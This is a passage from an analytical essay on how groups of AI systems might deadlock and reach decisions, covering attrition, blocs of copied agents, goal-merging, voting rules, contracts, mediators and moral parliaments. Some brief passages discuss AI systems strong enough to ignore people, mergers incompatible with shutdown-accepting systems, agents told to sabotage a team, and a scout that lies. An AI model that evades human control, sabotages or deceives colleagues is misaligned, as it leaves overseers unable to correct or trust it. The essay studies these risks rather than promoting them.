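Speed should make deadlock less likely when the only obstacle is that the parties do not know what the others want, because AI systems could quickly test proposals that politicians would need weeks of meetings to discuss. But speed helps less in a war of attrition, where a refusal is informative only because the party refusing loses something by it. If party B loses almost nothing by refusing a thousand times, party A learns little about how long B can hold out.

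AI systems may lose less by waiting than people do, which would make deadlock more likely. An AI agent does not get tired, lose its salary or face angry voters. Its owner loses whatever the stalled decision would have produced, but that loss may be small, as it was for many Belgians in 2010. However, if AI systems can prove to each other how much they lose by waiting, a war of attrition between them should end almost immediately, though the side losing more would have good reason to keep its records private.

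Forming a bloc from copies of one AI agent has two opposite effects on deadlock. It makes the bloc's promises more reliable, because there are no dissenting members who might reject what its negotiator has signed. It also makes the bloc less flexible, because identical members with identical instructions all refuse the same offers, whereas a party whose members disagree can often find a majority for at least one of several. In Tsebelis's theory, greater unity within each veto player makes the status quo harder to change. Copying therefore probably makes deadlock more likely between blocs whose positions are far apart, and less likely between blocs that could agree on a deal but doubt each other's ability to deliver it. The number of copies should matter little, since a thousand copies with the same goals block no more proposals than one does.

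Loyalty to a bloc makes deadlock more likely, as it did among Sweden's centre-right parties. Those parties were loyal partly because they feared the voters who supported their alliance. AI agents have no such voters, but they may have other ties. In Chen's experiments, most models' agents rarely left their group, even for a richer one, though they usually left if the group mistreated them. This is similar enough to the Swedish pattern to be a concern, but the agents were playing for points in a game, which are a weak substitute for an owner's interests.

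Deadlock also depends on whether members of a bloc can defect. Belgium and Sweden both got governments because some parties could leave their old partners and join the other side. Agents in a bloc could do the same if they had different owners, but not if they were copies that all answered to one owner. The copies' inability to defect is probably the difference from human politics that most favours lasting deadlock, and it would apply even if they had no loyalty to each other.

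Talks take longer after elections, partly because new leaders know less about each other, but new governments are also more likely to end an old stalemate. AI developers replace their models far more often than parties replace their leaders. A new model can read the full record of earlier talks, so replacing a model should lose less knowledge than replacing a politician. The new model may also give up a position its predecessor defended for months. Frequent replacement therefore probably makes a lasting deadlock less likely, provided the new model honours the old one's promises. If it does not, no one will want to sign an agreement shortly before an upgrade.

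Outside enforcement makes deadlock among AI systems less likely as long as people keep control of them. Owners can give new orders, courts can enforce contracts, and whoever runs a shared machine can impose a schedule. Few human factions have a superior this powerful, apart from those that bargain under a government. But an authority that is sure to step in can discourage compromise, as the negotiated rulemakings suggest and as Andric's agents may have shown. AI systems strong enough to ignore people would lose the protection of outside enforcement, and their disputes would look more like those between states. Outsiders can also profit from deadlock, as Poland's neighbours did when they paid deputies to use the veto. A rival developer that wanted a group of AI systems to fail would need to control only one member with a veto.

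## How a group of AI systems could reach decisions

Human groups have sometimes ended a deadlock by changing how they decide, as the European Community did when it dropped unanimity for many of its laws. AI systems could use most of the same procedures. They might also be able to merge into a single system with a combined goal, which people cannot do.

| Procedure | What it needs | How it breaks a deadlock | How it can fail |
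|---|---|---|---|
| Merging goals | Goals in a form the parties can combine, and a way to check the new system | One system makes all the decisions | The parties disagree about how much weight each goal gets |
| Majority vote | A fixed list of voters and a binding result | No single party can block a decision | The majority shuts out the rest, or voters misstate what they want |
| Unanimous vote with a default | A default that takes effect on time | The default applies if anyone refuses | A party that can live with the default refuses every offer |
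| Contract | Something to pay with, and someone to enforce payment | Payments change what each party gains by cooperating | The parties argue over the payments |
| Mediator | A program that every party trusts | The program acts for everyone who delegates to it | Too few parties delegate |
| Random ballot | A lottery that nobody can rig | Some option always wins | An option that most parties dislike can win |

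### Merging goals

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that do. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides things from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but leaves the owners with staff who have interests of their own. Two AIs could merge by building a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then handing over everything they know and own. They would need to check the new system only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and suggested that any society of AIs might choose to merge into one.

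The weighted average comes from a theorem by Harsanyi. If each member of a group has consistent preferences between gambles, the group does too, and the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, then the group must act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. A member's utility function scores each outcome by how much that member wants it.

Suppose that A and B merge, and the new system has 100 units of computing time to divide between their projects. A's goal has weight *w* and B's has weight 1 − *w*. Suppose also that their utilities are logarithmic, so that doubling its share is worth the same to a system however much it already has. The merged system then chooses A's share, *x*, to maximise

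*w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(100 − *x*).

The sum is largest when moving a little more time to A would add as much to the first term as it takes from the second, so *w*/*x* = (1 − *w*)/(100 − *x*), which gives *x* = 100*w*. A weight of 0.6 gives A 60 units, so if A was holding out for 70 units before the merger, it will now hold out for a weight of 0.7. If each would get 20 units without a deal, both gain from any weight between 0.2 and 0.8, and they can fail to agree on a weight for all the reasons they might fail to agree on a split.

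Merging is harder when each unit is worth the same to a system, however many it already has. The merged system then gives all 100 units to the party with the larger weight, and if the weights are equal, it has no preference between any two divisions. One party could therefore end up with less than the 20 units it would have had alone. A and B could toss a coin for the larger weight, which would give each 50 units on average, but the loser would have a strong incentive to back out, so both would need to hand over their assets before the toss.

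Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party checking that they have done so. This process might stop when only two groups are left, because no third party would remain to check them. Two rival blocs could therefore form even if every system were willing to unite.

Safety measures could prevent some mergers too. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that a system that lets people shut it down or change it apparently could not merge with one that does not, or with one that does so in a different way. The post also warns against relying on AI systems to preserve human laws for their own use, since merged systems would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

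### Betting on disagreements

When parties disagree about facts, Harsanyi's fixed weights can leave each of them expecting less than they would under another rule. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who share a robot to divide a cake. Each gets 30 points from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each of them expects 27 points. A robot with fixed, equal weights would always split the cake instead, giving them 20 points each, because splitting yields a total of 40 points and giving the whole cake to one person yields only 30.

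Critch proved that the best joint policy must shift the weights as the robot learns. The policy multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot later observed. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice's goal now counts nine times as much as Bob's, so the robot gives her the cake, in effect settling a bet that both of them wanted to make.

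Such a bet could allow some deals that overconfidence would otherwise prevent. In the earlier example, A put its chance of winning a fight over 100 units at 60 per cent and B put its own at 80, so no fixed split could satisfy both. If a harmless test of strength could replace the fight, A would value a winner-takes-all rule at 60 units and B would value it at 80, so both would accept it. A merged system would also carry out the bet after one side had lost, since the loser would have no means left to resist.

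Critch states that the result does not determine the parties' starting weights. Even a robot that served only Alice would be Pareto optimal. The result also doesn't account for what each party would get without a deal, which each has a reason to exaggerate to win a larger weight. It also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. If Bob had secretly tested the robot's sensors, Alice would be foolish to take the bet.

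A more basic objection is that current AI systems have no explicit utility functions to combine. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* argues that future systems seem less and less likely to have them, in which case merging goals may be no easier for AIs than for people. The post compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Defenders of merging reply that two systems might find the parts of their networks that encode their goals and average the outputs. That would take a far better understanding of neural networks than anyone has today.

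For now, the nearest thing to a merger is a single agent instructed to serve several users. In the shared-budget experiment, such an agent did much better than a team of agents working for separate users. But someone has to write its instructions, so rival owners would have to agree on how much each one's work should count.

### Voting

A majority vote stops one party from blocking a decision, but it gives voters a reason to misstate what they want. Suppose that seven systems are choosing between schedules X, Y and Z, with one vote each. Three like X best, two like Y best and Z second, and two like Z best and Y second. If they all vote honestly, X wins with three votes, although the other four systems like it least. The two supporters of Z can prevent this by voting for Y, which then wins by four votes to three. But if the supporters of Y also switch and vote for Z, Y and Z get two votes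 each and X still wins.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that when at least three options can win, every voting rule that doesn't involve chance either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards voters for misstating their preferences. AI systems that are good at predicting each other would probably notice opportunities to benefit from this more often than people do.

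A group can require unanimity, so that no member is outvoted, and set a default for when members don't all agree, so that the group doesn't wait forever. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained simple learning agents under such a rule. Each agent announces what it plans to do, sees the others' plans and decides whether to commit. The plans become binding only if every agent commits. Otherwise, each agent does as it likes. This solves the prisoner's dilemma. If both agents propose to cooperate, neither can gain by refusing to commit, because refusal frees the other to defect.

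Unanimity with a default works well when the parties agree on the best plan and only fear being cheated, but it leaves them to bargain when they prefer different plans. A rule of this kind therefore did not help A, B and C, who wanted different schedules for their shared machine.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules for groups of language models. Three agents discussed a question for up to five turns. Under the three consensus rules, the discussion ended once enough agents agreed with a proposed answer. Under the four voting rules, agents began voting after the third turn and discussed the question for another turn if the vote was tied.

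Voting produced more accurate answers than consensus on reasoning questions, by an average of 13.2 percentage points, and consensus did better on factual questions, by 2.8 points. The advantage for voting is less impressive than it looks because it came largely from a set of murder mysteries, on which the small model had trouble following the instructions under the consensus rules. A larger model from the same family did not show the same gap. Both models were versions of Llama 3, from 2024.

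Most discussions reached a decision in time, but groups using approval voting, in which each agent can vote for as many answers as it likes, ended undecided in 59 per cent of cases. The agents were so agreeable that they often approved every answer, which produced ties. A runoff settled a similar tie in AI Village's leadership election, and breaking ties at random would also work.

Agreement was also quick when the rules required it. Groups using consensus rules took an average of 1.42 rounds to agree, and groups using voting rules took 3.38, though the voting groups could not vote until late in the discussion. Even requiring unanimity caused little trouble. However, these agents had no interests to defend and lost nothing by changing their minds. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which agents debate a question, reports that 20.6 per cent of these systems settle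 on an answer by consensus. Developers who have seen consensus work among agents with a common task have little reason to expect it to work among agents that represent rivals.

### Contracts, mediators and judges

Contracts and mediators change what the parties gain by cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets nothing. A contract could require a lone defector to give its partner 2 points. Each player would then do better to cooperate whatever the other did, getting 3 points instead of 2 if the other cooperated and 2 instead of 1 if the other defected.

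A mediator in this game is a program that can move for a player according to a public plan. If both players delegate to it, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. Delegating is safe because a player that delegates can never be the only one to cooperate.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested both ideas in four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to cheat. The players ran on six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and were told to maximise their own points. When the rules allowed contracts or mediators, each player first designed one. The players then chose among the designs by approval vote, with ties broken at random, and could still refuse the winning design.

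The table gives the average score on a scale where 0 is what players get if they all defect and 1 is what they get if they all cooperate. The last column is for a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Rules of the game | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No help with cooperation | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |
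| Mediators | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's moves | 0.321 | Not tested |
| Changing partners, with a record that also covers partners' past partners | 0.227 | Not tested |

Voting was rarely an obstacle to agreement. In most settings, at least one design won the approval of every player 70 to 90 per cent of the time, so one well-designed proposal was often enough. Two weaker models, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, often failed to delegate to a mediator even when this was in their interest. This helps explain why contracts did better at first and mediators caught up once those models had become rare.

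But the players had an easier task than A, B and C. Full cooperation gave every player the same number of points in all four games, so they did not have to argue over shares before cooperating. Even so, contracts moved points from some players to others. With contracts, a version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557, though its results varied widely. Agents that noticed such a pattern might bargain harder over the terms.

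Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be stable under contracts and mediators, but so can a state in which everyone rejects every contract and defects. The experiment's software also carried out every contract automatically, whereas rival AI systems would need a court, a shared machine or a program holding their resources to enforce theirs. With such an enforcer, they could also specify in advance what happens if the vote fails, as in a safe Pareto improvement.

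A group can also let a separate arbiter decide. Anthropic asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs and review each other's findings, and had an arbiter rule on which flaws were real and new. A group running on Mythos Preview found 266. This was an easy case for an arbiter, since an agent whose report was rejected could look for another flaw. An arbiter dividing a fixed budget could give one agent more only by giving others less. Like the team leads in the release experiment, it might do harm if it did not know whose work mattered most.

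### Pooling what the agents know

A group can make a decision quickly and get it wrong because its members never pool what they know. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of the first candidate. The second has four strengths, and each agent knows a different one. Every agent therefore knows three strengths of the first candidate but only one of the second, so the group picks the first unless its members share what only they know.

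Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this type, on topics such as hiring, investment and buying property. The agents discussed the evidence and then voted. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running on the other models chose it only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, worse than tossing a coin, because the facts all four agents knew favoured the worse option. Single agents that had all the facts were right nearly every time. Anthropic ran 400 trials per model, so chance is unlikely to explain these results.

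The failure can happen because an agent never mentions a fact that only it knows, or because it mentions the fact and then gives way once the others seem to agree. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence of agents giving way. The researchers put four different models in a team, let them talk for four rounds and took a majority vote. On five sets of test questions, the teams scored 6.3 to 41.1 per cent below their best member, even when told which member that was. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The AI teams tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more.

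The opposite happened in Andric's negotiations, where agents without private ledgers refused almost every compromise. This is most likely because Andric gave each agent demands to defend, while the agents in these teams only had to find the right answer. Language models can apparently compromise too little or too much depending on the task, so a procedure that works for one kind of decision may work badly for another.

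Giving way can protect a team from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one member to sabotage the team, the results barely got worse, because the team diluted the saboteur's views as it had diluted the expert's. Anthropic sees a similar tension between trusting too much and trusting too little. In a separate test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 per cent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Making an agent more suspicious would help it in this test, but could also make it ignore an honest colleague who alone knows something important.

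Changing the order of the discussion may work better than making the agents more or less trusting. Kaesberg and colleagues had each agent write its own answer first, then showed it only the others' answers from the previous turn, with no open discussion. This raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points on one set of reasoning questions. Longer discussions before a vote tended to lower accuracy slightly.

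All these agents wanted their group to choose well. Agents with rival goals would have a reason to withhold useful facts or invent false ones, so a vote between them could rest on even poorer information. A single merged system would avoid this if the parties shared everything they knew.

### A parliament inside one system

Merging AI systems does not necessarily remove disagreement. A single system, merged or not, might have several aims that it cannot reduce to one formula. Philosophers have studied a similar problem in people who are unsure which moral theory is right.

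In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) suggest that a person unsure which moral theory is true should imagine a parliament whose delegates bargain and then vote. Each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 per cent credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30 per cent to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent to one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent to a rule against ever eating pork.

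Following the most likely theory would mean ordering the pork pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Choosing the dish most likely to be permissible would mean ordering the linguine, which two theories with a combined credence of 50 per cent allow. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry. Few delegates like it best, but none strongly objects to it.

To encourage such compromises, they recommend proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose one theory has 60 delegates and another has 40. Each theory's favourite option is worth 10 points to its own delegates and nothing to the others, while a compromise is worth 7 points to both groups. Under majority rule, the larger group would take its 10 points and leave the smaller with nothing. With a lottery, if both groups voted for their favourites, the larger could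 expect only 6 points and the smaller 4, so both prefer to vote for the compromise.

This rule cannot produce a deadlock, because a party that refuses to compromise only sends the matter to the lottery, but the lottery may pick something that nearly everyone dislikes. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain as if there would be a lottery, and then choosing the option with the most votes. Imaginary delegates can stay unaware that no lottery takes place, but a group of AI systems would eventually notice, as would the parts of one system if they could learn from experience. A party might also gain by starting with an extreme demand, since the others would offer more to keep that option out of the draw.

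Taking decisions one at a time can also leave every part of a system worse off. Suppose three parts have equal votes and face three proposals. Each proposal would give two of the parts one point each and take three points from the third, with a different part losing each time. Every proposal passes by two votes to one, and each part ends up one point worse off than if all three proposals had failed. The parts could avoid this by voting on the proposals as a package. Newberry and Ord point out that combining more decisions solves more problems of this kind, but that a parliament trying to settle every future choice at once would face an impossibly complicated decision.

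Dividing the resources is another way to avoid a vote. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss splitting donations between charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them, much as some large philanthropists already do. A system that gave each of its aims a separate budget would rarely deadlock over money, but it would still need another procedure for choices it cannot split, such as whether to sign a treaty.

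### Could a system deadlock with itself?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has applied the idea of a coalition to single AI systems. *Coalitional agency* treats a system's goals as smaller agents that pursue their own interests and bargain over how the whole system develops. On this view, a goal that gained influence early could keep it even after other goals became far more sophisticated, much as an adult may still honour a childhood ambition. A smaller agent that cared about people might also have more influence than its size alone would give it, because it could warn people about the other agents. Ngo describes the idea as speculative, and commenters have complained that it does not define what a goal is.

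The parts of such a system would have some advantages over separate agents. Their shared memory would make bluffing harder. They would also share the losses from doing nothing, whereas an agent with a separate owner can sometimes wait with little loss while others are harmed.

Promises between goals in the same mind would still be hard to rely on, because no court enforces them and a later version of the system may see an old bargain as a serious mistake. Ngo tentatively suggests that a system that breaks its past self's promises should expect its future self to break the ones it makes now, which gives it a reason to keep the old ones. This argument is more convincing for a system that expects to exist for a long time than for one that its developer will soon replace.

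An internal deadlock is most likely if every part can veto every action. If three parts each object to 30 per cent of possible actions, independently of one another, only 34 per cent of actions are acceptable to all three. The system could still act, but it would often do nothing or continue what it was already doing. Ngo compares the danger to rot in organisations, where too many people gradually get a say in each decision. Giving each part its own area of responsibility would help. So would reorganising the parts from time to time, though a part might not trust a reorganisation that it did not control.

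The AI systems in a group might do better to bargain over a procedure than over each outcome, since no one can list every choice the group will face. They could use a different method for each kind of decision, such as a prediction market for questions of fact, an auction for the right to carry out a plan, and a vote on which aims matter most. None of these methods gives any single system a general veto.

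Lasting deadlock within a system seems less likely than deadlock between separate systems, because a developer would probably retrain or stop selling a system that often failed to act. Occasional paralysis seems more plausible, especially over rare decisions that training never covered. It could also affect the system's dealings with others. A system whose parts must all approve a deal could reject what its own negotiator had agreed, as Sweden's Centre Party did, and other systems could just as easily mistake its warnings for a bluff.
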